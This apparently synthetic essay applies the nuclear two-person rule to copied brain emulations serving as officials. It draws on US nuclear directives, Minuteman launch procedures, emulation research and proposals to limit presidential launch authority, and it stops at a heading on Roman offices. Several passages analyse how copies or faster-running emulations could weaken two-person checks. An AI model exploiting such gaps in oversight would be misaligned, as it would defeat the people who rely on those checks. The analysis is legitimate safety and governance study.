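# The two-person rule for emulated officials who can be copied

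## Brain emulations, copies and forks

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, to be present for a critical task. Nuclear forces apply it so that nobody is alone with a weapon. A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. No human emulation exists today, but anyone who had one could duplicate it like any other file. The drafters of the two-person rule never had to consider whether copies of one person count as separate people.

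Suppose a government has appointed emulations to some of its offices and requires two officials to approve one kind of order because it is irreversible. Two emulated officials receive such an order separately, hold separate keys, and both approve it. Technicians started both from the same scan of one woman, so they began with the same childhood memories, professional training, convictions and blind spots, and they have had only a week of separate experience since. It is unclear whether the second approval adds the check that a second person is meant to provide.

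No one appears to have published a two-person rule for emulations, so any proposal has to draw on nuclear directives, the mathematics of reliability, research on collusion and a small, mostly speculative literature about emulations.

### A family tree of three emulations

Technicians scan the brain of A, the woman in the example, and build an emulation from the scan. They can halt the emulation at any moment and save its complete state. A saved state from which they start further emulations is called a template. On Monday morning they start A1 and A2 from one template. At that instant A1 and A2 are copies, meaning that they come from the same template and neither has had any separate experience. By evening A1 has read one file and A2 another, so they have become forks, meaning that they share a past up to a known moment and have lived separately since. The two officials in the example are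 therefore week-old forks, although most people would call them copies.

B1 is an emulation run from a scan of a second person, B. A lineage consists of all the emulations that descend from one human being's scan, so A1 and A2 belong to one lineage and B1 to another.

| Pair | When | Past in common | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | The moment both start | Everything | Copies |
| A1 and A2 | One week later | Everything up to the template | Forks of one lineage |
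| A1 and B1 | At any time | No personal memories from before the scans | Different lineages |

The vocabulary has precedents in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which discusses templates, lineages, and "copy-siblings" that come from a common ancestor. It also describes saving an emulation after it has learned what a task requires and starting copies from that later point, so a template can hold much more than the original scan. If A's emulation trains for two years as a weapons officer before anyone saves the template, A1 and A2 share that training, including any mistakes the instructors made. Technicians can also undo a separation. If they shut down A1 and A2 on Friday and start two replacements from Monday's template, the pair in office are copies again.

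Biology offers no close precedent for a pair of exact copies, because even genetically identical animals start with small differences. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, note that genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, and that genetically identical flies show stable individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. Copies of an emulation start out the same, so any differences between them must arise while they run.

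No one knows how large that difference would be. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an emulation begins with its human original's memories, personality and values at the time of the scan, and that its own experience shapes it from then on. On that assumption, A1 and A2 have every reason to agree at first and some reason to disagree later, but it doesn't specify how quickly disagreement would develop.

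Running speed complicates the count of days. An emulation has its experiences as fast as its hardware allows, and the host operator, who controls the computers on which the emulations run, can give one of them more computing power than another. The speed ratio is the number of seconds that the faster emulation experiences while the slower experiences one. If, for example, A1 runs at ordinary human speed and A2 runs 100 times faster, the ratio is 100. An hour's delay for A1 is then more than four days for A2, and after one calendar week A2 has lived 700 days since the template, while A1 has lived seven. Knowing that a copy was forked a week ago is therefore of little use without knowing which emulation's time is being counted.

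The difference between a simulation and an emulation also matters for an official. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 definition by Sandberg and Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a program trained on A's memoranda might handle routine orders just as A would but still be a poor guide to her response to unfamiliar ones, and irreversible orders are likely to be unfamiliar.

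### Why a government might appoint emulations

One reason is that an emulation would have human motives. Zanichelli and colleagues list among the field's aims the hope that AI systems with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align with human values. An emulated official would bring a person's conscience to the job, and her colleagues could judge her much as they judge one another. But people with ordinary human motives also panic, take bribes and hold grudges, and the two-person rule exists to guard against these failings.

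Much would then depend on whose brain was scanned. Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first person to upload with choosing Supreme Court justices, UN secretaries-general and the first American astronauts. They recommend volunteers and a long training period in which the selectors get to know each candidate, and they advise against a popular vote. They were considering a single first upload. In a civil service of copies, a mistake in selection would do more damage, because any flaw A had when she was scanned would be present in every office her lineage held.

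A stronger attraction is that emulations can be tested before appointment in ways that human candidates cannot. Shulman proposes that examiners put copies of a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while monitoring its software directly. Copies later started from the same state would share the motives and loyalties the examiners had found. A human candidate who has faced a staged crisis will remember it, but examiners can run a thousand variations on an emulation, each with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier trials. Their findings apply to the official in office only as long as that official stays close to the tested state, and only if the host operator really started the official from that state.

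*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American essay on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, points out that faster hardware and repeated copying could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. A ministry could then fill a thousand posts with copies instead of new recruits. Shulman adds that an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, so that no worker was ever tired.

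In the same paper, Shulman writes that a government could use billions of copies started from saved emulations to fill its army, police and civil service with officers who all held the same convictions. A fresh copy would replace each officer after a short period, before the officer's outlook could drift. He writes that a government could use this system to ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but could equally use it to maintain a permanent tyranny.

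The essay in Scientific American is more wary of creating emulations at all. It doubts that anyone can yet tell whether uploads would be conscious, and sees no guarantee that they would manage the world's dangers better than people do. A government that had already decided to employ emulations would face a narrower problem. Finding, scanning and testing A would be slow and expensive, but a second officer from the same template would then cost little more than the computing time. An officer from B would require the whole programme again. None of the sources makes this point, but the economics they describe imply that pressure to save money would tend to put A1 and A2 at the console together unless somebody insisted on B1.

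### How far the technology has come

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Doing so would require recording what neurons do in a living animal, mapping how they connect, and building a model that runs. Mapping has advanced fastest. To produce a connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct it.

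In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a complete map of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. It covers about 160,000 neurons (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and they describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Most of the other figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

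| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 (male) | Complete, both sexes | Responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, correction unfinished | Mostly single circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
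| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Simplified runs that test computing capacity |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from about $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in one person's brain would cost $8.6 trillion. That sum is only an illustration, since prices are falling but human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

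A wiring map also lacks much of the information needed to model a working brain. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes what modellers add to the map in the best-known fly model. The map shows which neurons connect and at how many points. A separate program predicts which chemical each synapse uses, and the modellers assign every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When experimenters tested the model's predictions by activating the named cells in live flies, some predictions held and others failed.

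In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, used that model for the most publicized claim of the year. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons driving a virtual insect that walked, groomed itself and fed. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. Every 15 milliseconds the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads the output of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body, and passes the result to separate controllers that move the legs. Engineers had trained those controllers to imitate real flies, and they chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, for instance, the speed of a turn.

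Neuroscientists objected that a lifelike walk proves little about the brain behind it. In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to the same sort of fly body and trained the interface between the two, and the fly walked. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded to The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The forum essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued for a different kind of evidence, such as the known pattern of neural activity by which a fly's brain tracks its heading. Carboncopies, an organization that follows the field, called for agreed definitions and success criteria.

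The dispute extends beyond flies. Testing before appointment works only if examiners can tell an emulation of A from something that merely behaves like her, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that the field has no standard test for this, even for small animals. They add that quite different parameter settings can produce similar activity, so a model that matches the data well may still have the wrong mechanism.

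Nearly everything needed to emulate a human brain is missing. There is no map of the brain, no way to record all its neurons at work, and no agreement among researchers on which biological details they could safely leave out. Computing power is less of an obstacle than memory and the links between processors, but even simplified models of a mammal's brain are hard to run in real time on present machines. An official who thinks a hundred times faster than her colleagues is therefore hypothetical both as an emulation and in her speed. Eon's account lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger among the things its fly largely lacks. Learning matters most for a two-person rule, because forks diverge as they form different memories. Two runs of a brain that cannot learn might differ in their activity from moment to moment, but they would not have different memories after a week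 apart.

No experiment can therefore show at present how alike A1 and A2 would remain, so the analysis has to start from the rule itself. Some of the dangers it guards against would not affect both officers just because they came from one template. If a hardware fault garbles the order on A1's computer, A2 can still read it correctly on a separate machine. But if A's training left her with a false belief about what the order means, A1 and A2 both have that belief, and B1 may not. For each of the rule's protections, the question is whether it needs two different minds or only two running processes.

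## What the nuclear rule requires and what it assumes

The general American rule is the seventh of twelve general safety rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). It is three sentences long and covers every US nuclear weapon in military custody. At least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a weapon, or with certain components that each service designates. They must understand the safety and security requirements of the task and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in it. The rule binds the people who handle weapons and carry out launch orders, but not the President, who can order a launch alone.

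Most of the detail here comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), a mandatory instruction that covers the two-person rule, which the service calls the Two-Person Concept, and other safeguards. It replaced the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which previously contained the rule. The safety rules for stored weapons that the U.S. Air Force (2024) issued in December still refer to the 2020 instruction.

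### Who may form a team

A team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorized, and a supervisor must verify that each of them meets five requirements. Each must:

- hold a certification from the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which screens people for nuclear duty;
- know the safety and security requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
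- have completed nuclear surety training, which ends in a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80 percent and which everyone repeats every 15 months;
- have the task as an assigned duty.

To detect a wrong act, a person must be able to see it as well as recognize that it is wrong. An older order from the Department of Energy, which builds and dismantles the country's warheads, required each member to have technical knowledge and to be "in a position to detect" incorrect operations. A colleague who knew the procedure but was facing away from the work would not meet this requirement.

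Team members must also act on what they detect. The U.S. Air Force requires them to take immediate steps to prevent or stop a wrong act, to report deviations to a supervisor at once, and to keep watch until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. A service member who neglects these duties violates Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Anyone who doesn't meet the five requirements may enter only under the escort of a full team, so one qualified officer can't escort a visitor alone.

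All five requirements apply to one person at a time, and none of them compares the members with each other. A1 and A2 share a template, so if its training and screening satisfy the requirements for A1, they also satisfy them for A2. A commander who followed the list literally could assign both to the task as a valid team.

Two further conditions concern the pair. Two people with only interim certifications may not form a team, and the people who control entry to a no-lone zone may not form a team with anyone inside it. Both conditions were in the 2013 instruction, and the U.S. Air Force kept them in 2020.

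Neither text gives a reason for the ban on interim pairs. One possible reason is that an interim certification is provisional and leaves some doubt about its holder, and a fully certified partner limits the harm if that doubt proves justified. The doubts about two interim-certified humans would be separate, and both would have to prove justified before the pair failed completely. If A1 and A2 came from a template with an interim certification, the same doubt would apply to both. The Air Force would therefore seem to have a stronger reason to reject the two copies than it has to reject two interim-certified humans.

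The condition on entry controllers prevents the person who lets someone in from also being the one who watches them afterwards. A controller who could also complete the team inside could admit an accomplice and then serve as that accomplice's only check. The Two-Person Concept also applies to the controllers' own post, so the door and the zone behind it have separate pairs. Here too, the rule requires properly divided roles as well as enough people.

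### A violation is an opportunity

In 2013 the U.S. Air Force wrote that the two-person concept ensures that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act" on a weapon. In 2020 it wrote, more cautiously, that the concept serves to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The later wording fits with how the Department of Defense describes its safety measures. It concedes that they cannot give absolute assurance and describes them as layers that reduce the number of single points of failure.

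Under both Air Force texts, a violation occurs when someone alone in a no-lone zone could have damaged or tampered with a weapon, the system it belongs to or a critical component, even if they touched nothing. If a technician spends five minutes alone beside a warhead reading a newspaper, colleagues who find out must report it. They don't have to establish what he intended or did, which would often be difficult afterwards.

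The rule sometimes allows team members to be out of sight. When more than two people maintain the watch, one may use a lavatory inside the no-lone zone unobserved if the compartment gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is and why. Team members may also lose sight of each other briefly when a task makes constant observation unsafe or physically impossible.

The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the rule's aim as ensuring that no lone individual has "unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. An earlier department order, *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (1990), defined access as being close enough to a nuclear explosive to tamper with it or detonate it. The department's current order, *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), still makes the two-person concept mandatory and requires annual training on its purpose.

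A supervisor can satisfy the rule by having someone watch a person or by controlling what that person can access. Controlling access is easier to adapt to emulated officials. A no-lone zone for A1 and A2 would be a set of commands and files that neither could use without the other. Watching is harder because an emulation has no natural location in a room. A2 would count as present only if she could see what A1 was doing, understand it and intervene before it took effect.

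### When one person may be alone

The U.S. Air Force allows three kinds of deviation from the two-person rule, including those authorized by a particular weapon system's safety rules and those made in an emergency that immediately threatens people or a weapon's security. War exercises don't count as emergencies, and the unit must report what happened. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense does not permit anyone to use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

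The third deviation applies to maintenance at missile launch control centers, and it shows how other measures can replace a second person. Once the crew has removed all critical components, one qualified person may watch a particular door alone. Two combination locks must secure the entrance. In one arrangement, the person at the door knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also closes the door with a numbered wire seal and confirms the number with an office elsewhere when it applies the seal and again when it breaks it. Nobody may store spare seals on site. In the other arrangement, the maintenance team divides the two combinations among its members, and the person at the door knows neither.

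An amended edition from the U.S. Air Force (2020) adds an explicit ban on any team member ever knowing both combinations. The same principle applies to critical components in storage, which can be left unattended in a vault with two locks if no one person can open both and if motion and door detectors report to a post that is always staffed.

In these cases, protection against a lone intruder depends on two people each holding a different secret and on a record that one person can't alter alone, rather than on anybody's judgement. Two copies might be able to provide that much, as long as each holds only her own secret.

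### How a Minuteman crew launches

The best-known use of two people is the launch of a Minuteman missile. Published accounts describe slightly different periods and equipment, but the main steps are these:

1. Two officers in an underground launch control center receive an encrypted order, known as an emergency action message.
2. Both must agree that the order is valid. They compare its code with a sealed authenticator, an envelope that contains a verification code. The authenticators are in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. A photograph in Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life* (2015) shows such a safe at a center near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.
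3. The officers take out two launch keys, strap themselves into their chairs in case of a nuclear strike on the center, and insert the keys into their consoles. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the commander calls out codes to verify the message and the deputy repeats them.
4. The missile must also be enabled with a code. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares this step to cocking a single-action pistol.
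5. The officers turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both.
6. The launch still needs a second "vote" from outside. The National Park Service, which looks after the former Delta One launch control center in South Dakota, explains that it could come from another center or from an airborne command post.

If the second vote comes from another launch control center, four officers have turned keys. A person who wanted to launch a missile without authority would need help from a partner in the same room and from people somewhere else.

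The layout of the room helps enforce the rule. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, describes the two keys as farther apart than a single human can reach within a short interval. According to *Launch Control Center Interior*, the designers of the first Minuteman centers seated the two officers apart partly to prevent one of them from attempting a launch alone.

The crew's officers must agree that an order is authentic, but the procedure includes no step for judging whether it is wise.

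### Two officers can fail together

The presence of two qualified people doesn't guarantee that either will object. One officer in a missile launch control center may sleep during a shift, but both must be awake when the heavy blast door is open. Crews broke this rule twice in 2013, at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in April and at Malmstrom in May, by deliberately leaving the door open while one of the two officers slept. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, which relays an Associated Press report, adds that the Air Force punished both the commander and the deputy in each case.

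These are joint failures, in which both members of a pair fail on the same occasion. On paper each center had two certified officers, but one was asleep and the other was taking part in the breach. The incidents show that sharing a shift can turn a partner into an accomplice, even when both are ordinary humans with separate upbringings. Two incidents can't show how often crews fail this way, especially since a pair that agrees to break a rule has no reason to report itself. The outside vote offers some protection, because two officers who have grown careless together still can't launch a missile without people who work elsewhere.

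### The rule's four jobs

The directives' wording and the launch procedure suggest that the second person does four jobs, though none of the directives divides the rule this way.

| Job | Where it appears | What it needs from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Deny anyone a lone opportunity | Violations defined by opportunity, two locks, divided combinations | Neither can use the other's access |
| Catch errors | Each member must promptly detect an incorrect act | One notices what the other misses |
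| Deter betrayal | Each member must stop and report an unauthorized act | Neither can count on the other's help |
| Survive the capture of one person | Separated keys, a second launch vote | Control of one doesn't bring control of the other |

The first job is the most mechanical. It succeeds whenever one person acting alone can't get at the weapon, even if the second person is inattentive, as long as her key stays in her pocket. An automatic lock can do much of this job.

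Catching errors requires attention and knowledge. Suppose an officer misreads a step in a checklist and is about to connect the wrong cable. She isn't hiding anything and would welcome a correction. Her partner helps only if he reads the step correctly, so his value depends on how often the two make the same mistake at the same time.

In a betrayal, unlike an error, the first person is trying to defeat the second. The U.S. Air Force uses the term "cognizant agent" for a clandestine agent who has authorized access to a classified system and conducts or supports an attack on it. Such a person has passed the screening and knows the procedures. To act, he must deceive or recruit his partner, and if he approaches the wrong partner, she will report him. Deterrence therefore depends on his being unsure how she will respond.

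In the fourth case, an enemy might threaten the family of even a loyal member, steal her credentials or force her to turn her key. The rule works if the other member is still free to refuse. It is weaker against an attack that reaches both at once, such as an armed group entering the room. The second launch vote compensates by putting other decision-makers in another place.

A measure can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Two locks stop one person from entering alone but don't help anyone notice a misread checklist. An observer without a key might catch every error but be unable to stop a quick act of sabotage. Emulated officials should therefore be assessed on each of the four jobs separately, because a pair of copies could keep some of the protection and lose the rest.

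### What the rule takes for granted

The authors of these directives were writing for human beings, and some facts about human beings were too obvious to write down.

One assumption is that two people have two separate minds. The team requirements call for testing each person separately because nobody doubted that the second person would bring her own memories and judgement. Members of a missile crew resemble each other because they have had the same training and examinations, but they arrive with different histories. With the copies A1 and A2, the commander can count two running processes, but he can't learn from that count whether one would notice or resist anything that the other wouldn't.

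The launch room relies on bodies more literally, because the two key switches are twelve feet apart and one officer can't reach both. An emulated officer would presumably turn her "key" by sending a command, so the distance wouldn't matter. The host operator would instead have to set permissions that stop A1 from sending A2's command.

The directives also assume that both people experience time at the same rate. A team member must detect a wrong act "promptly" and take "immediate" steps to stop it, a "momentary" breach may be harmless, and the keys must turn simultaneously. These terms become ambiguous when the two people run at different speeds. Suppose A2 runs 100 times faster than A1. If A1 looks away for three seconds, A2 has five minutes of her own time to act. A lapse that the Air Force would excuse between two humans might then give A2 a substantial opportunity, at least where the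 machinery could respond at her speed.

Finally, the ban on knowing both combinations assumes that nobody can duplicate a person. Suppose that A1 has learned the first combination and A2 the second. A2's computer fails, and technicians replace her with a new emulation started from a recent save of A1. The replacement already knows the first combination. Once somebody tells her the second so that she can take over A2's duties, one individual knows both. Nobody had to lie, steal or break into a room for this to happen, because the technicians could copy a person, which was impossible when the Air Force wrote the rule.

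### Personnel or software?

Another gap appears when a commander tries to certify A1 for duty. The Department of Defense requires both personnel and software to be certified before any operation with a nuclear weapon, but by different processes. People qualify through training, an evaluation of their individual proficiency and the reliability program. Weapon-system software goes through a design process in which the program manager supplies safety data, independent analysts examine it, and the military service decides whether to certify the product.

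The Air Force has separate manuals for the reliability of people and the safety of nuclear software. Inside Defense reports that a manual of April 2024 governs how the service selects and maintains reliable individuals. Another manual contains the safety criteria for nuclear software. A photograph in *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (Catanach, 2025) shows engineers at the Air Force Safety Center rewriting that manual in June 2025.

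An emulated officer could arguably belong to both categories. She would have a person's training and motives, which the reliability program assesses. If she were connected directly to the launch equipment, she might also meet the U.S. Air Force definition of critical software, which covers applications and data loaded into a weapon system that could cause an unauthorized critical signal if not properly protected.

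Whether emulated officers were classed as software or as people would affect how alike the two officers remained. Under the Department of Defense rules, any change to software, procedures, equipment or facilities that could degrade nuclear surety requires a new certification. The requirement leaves out people, who learn things every day and would otherwise need constant recertification. An emulation's software changes as it learns, so a cautious certifier might decide that a month's experience had altered A1 enough to require another review.

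An easy way to avoid repeated reviews would be to restart A1 and A2 from the certified template every morning, so that the software always matched the version the examiners had approved. But each restart would also make the two officers copies again by erasing any separate experience they had gained, which is one of the few sources of difference between them.

If the Air Force classed them only as personnel, A1 and A2 could keep learning and might slowly diverge. But the requirements for a two-person team include no check for whether someone has edited or paused an officer overnight, or replaced her with an earlier version. Applying both sets of rules would be safer, but someone would first have to decide how much an emulated officer may learn before she needs certifying again.

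The U.S. Air Force's software rules separate the organization that develops critical software from the organization that verifies it, so the people who wrote the code do not approve it. The team requirements include no comparable rule about the origins of the two people who stand beside a weapon. That omission has been tolerable for humans because they come from different families and have lived different lives. If one laboratory scanned A, built A1 and A2 from the scan and tested them both, the Air Force would have reason to require that the two officers be independent of each other, as it already does for the two organizations.

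## From guarding a weapon to holding an office

The two officers in a Minuteman launch center check each other while they carry out an order, but the President can give that order without anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. A two-person rule for A1 and A2 would have to cover people who make decisions, and the American nuclear system offers no model for that.

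### The President's sole authority

The President would normally talk to other people before a launch. If warning systems detected an attack, he would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who would describe the attack and his options. To give an order, he would identify himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries. The chairman would have no vote. General Mark Milley, who held that post in 2021, told Congress that year that his part would be to authenticate the President's orders and make sure the President was fully informed.

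One reason for this arrangement is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide. Another reason is distrust of the military. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman introduced sole authority at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. Later safeguards, such as electronic locks called permissive action links, also guarded against launches the President had not ordered. In the Princeton Alumni Weekly article *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair said that Cold War thinking was "to assume sane leadership at the top".

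Some other nuclear states seem to share the decision more widely. According to *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, almost all of them claim to have a version of the two-person rule, and many give an important role to a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff, although the details are often unclear.

### Harold Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had served in Vietnam with the Air Rescue Service, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base for Minuteman crew duty. Richard Nixon was President, and the Watergate scandal was at its height. Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. He knew how a crew confirms that an order is authentic. He assumed that somebody above him also checked the President's decision, and he wanted to know how.

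The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he got no satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he needed to know because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and his career ended in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had attached his own conditions to turning the key. Hering denied this and said he had always been willing to follow orders, though with a troubled conscience if nobody would tell him what the checks were.

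The Air Force had a reason to keep such judgements away from its crews. If every crew assessed the President's sanity, some might refuse a genuine order, and junior officers would hold a veto that no voter or law had given them. But no official further up the chain of command had the job of answering Hering's question either.

Senior officers do have an informal check on launch orders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, has written that members of the military must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. General John Hyten, who held the same command in 2017, likewise said he would offer the President alternatives to an illegal strike (Insinna 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push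 back on illegal launch order*). But no procedure requires the officer and the President to agree before a launch goes ahead.

### What would the second official check?

A technician works from a written procedure, so her partner can tell when she departs from it, even without knowing the reasons for it. But an official has to decide matters that no procedure settles, so a colleague may disagree with her even when she has done nothing wrong.

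Suppose the irreversible order before A1 and A2 would open a dam's emergency spillway, flooding a valley of farms to save a city downstream. A1 approves it. If A2's instructions are only to check the decision, she can only ask whether she would have made it herself. Her disagreement might mean that A1 made a mistake, or just that she cares more about farms than A1 does.

Now suppose the law lets them open the spillway only at this dam, only when two gauges show the water above a stated level, and only after the police confirm that the valley is empty. A2 now has a standard for checking whether the order is legal, whether it falls within A1's authority, and whether the required evidence is there. If the police report is missing, she must refuse, however much she wants to save the city. The standard still leaves some discretion, such as whether to open the gates now or wait an hour for the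 next forecast.

A second signature on the order could therefore mean several different things:

| Duty | Question for the second official | Present practice for a US nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate | Did the authorized person really give this order? | Officers check codes at several levels |
| Certify as lawful | Does the law allow this order in these circumstances? | Commanders may object, but no certificate is necessary |
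| Agree that it is wise | Is this the right thing to do? | The President decides alone |

An order can be genuine but unlawful, or lawful but foolish. An official who only authenticates orders must pass a foolish one if it is genuine, while an official who has to agree that an order is wise shares the decision. Authentication depends largely on codes and records, which the copies A1 and A2 could hold separately. To certify an order as lawful, A2 has to interpret the law, which she learned to do in the same lessons as A1. To judge whether it is wise, she relies on values and experience that she shares almost entirely with A1. A copy's approval would therefore add least where the duty requires the most judgement, though no source tests this.

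### Proposals for a second official

In November 2017, days after a Senate hearing on the President's launch authority, two Columbia University professors published the best-known proposal, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017). It would require two certifications before the United States used nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the President, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither official has a formal role in the process today, as *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, an essay opposed to such limits, points out.

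Betts and Waxman wanted to guard against two opposite failures. A president might order a first strike without proper deliberation, and the military might simply comply. Or a president might have good reason to give the order, and officers might refuse because they doubted it was genuine or thought it immoral. The two professors regard the second failure as a serious danger to civilian control, even though some people would welcome it. Under their plan, officers would have firm legal grounds to resist an order that came without the certificates, and less reason to doubt one that came with them. The certificates would also make it harder for a hacker, or a rogue aide with access to the launch codes, to pass off a false order as the President's.

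Either cabinet member could act through a designee, which is practical when a secretary is on an aircraft or in hospital but would be risky in a government of emulations. A defense secretary from A's lineage could name A1, an attorney general from the same lineage could name A2, and the two certificates would come from officials who were the same person a week earlier. Any such government would also have to decide whether emulations may take part at all. Dumbacher notes that US policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, and its drafters had no need to consider whether an emulation of a human counts as human.

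A bill now before Congress takes a similar approach but makes one official responsible for both certificates. Representative Scott Peters introduced *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* in May of that year with two cosponsors. It would bar spending on a first strike unless the defense secretary had certified to five congressional leaders, no more than seven days beforehand, that the President's decision was "valid and legal". The President alone would still decide whether the strike was in the country's best interests. No certificate would be needed after a declaration of war, in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or a listed ally, or when warning systems had detected an incoming missile.

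Other reformers want Congress to take part in the decision. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, introduced in both chambers in January 2025, would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton administration, made a milder proposal in the Los Angeles Times article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026). The President would consult a few senior cabinet members and legislators, when time allowed, to ensure that an order was "both lawful and wise". Of these plans, only this one would have unelected colleagues consider whether a strike was wise, and they would have no power to stop it.

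None of this has become law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the Peters bill still in committee in mid-2026, and the House version of the rival bill was in committee too. Dumbacher writes that few members have signed on to such legislation and that it seems unlikely to advance. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, reported that Congress adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

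### Delay, deadlock and the Constitution

Critics say that more signatures would slow a launch when minutes matter. Betts and Waxman reply that their certificates would not apply under enemy attack, and the Peters bill makes the same exception. This exception answers the objection for retaliation, but less completely for a first strike, because a president might want to destroy an enemy's missiles just before they left the ground, when no warning system would yet have detected anything.

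The constitutional objection is harder to settle. The Congressional Research Service describes sole authority as inherent in the President's role as commander in chief, which would leave Congress little room to divide it. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that the authority also reflects statutes, which Congress can amend. A backgrounder from Rep. Scott Peters's office argues that Congress has room to act because the Constitution does not define the commander in chief's powers. Betts and Waxman defend their certificates as a way to ensure that the military carries out the President's commands properly. They would leave the attorney general to judge each case, so Congress would not first have to decide when a president may act alone. A government that created a new office for emulations could avoid much of this dispute by requiring two signatures from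 the start.

A two-person rule can also cause deadlock. If the defense secretary refuses to certify a first strike and the President insists, the strike does not happen. Supporters of the certificates would presumably accept that, since they consider a mistaken first strike worse than a missed one. The balance could be different at the dam, because a dispute between A1 and A2 might flood the city.

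An American president can also easily end a deadlock by dismissing the secretary. Andreasen and Lake doubt that a military officer's refusal would stop a president who was "willing to fire and replace anyone standing in his or her way", and the same doubt applies to cabinet members, whom the president can dismiss at will. An official who can choose or remove the colleague who checks her in effect controls that check. The nuclear directives address a similar weakness by keeping entry controllers out of the teams they admit.

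### How the Romans paired an office

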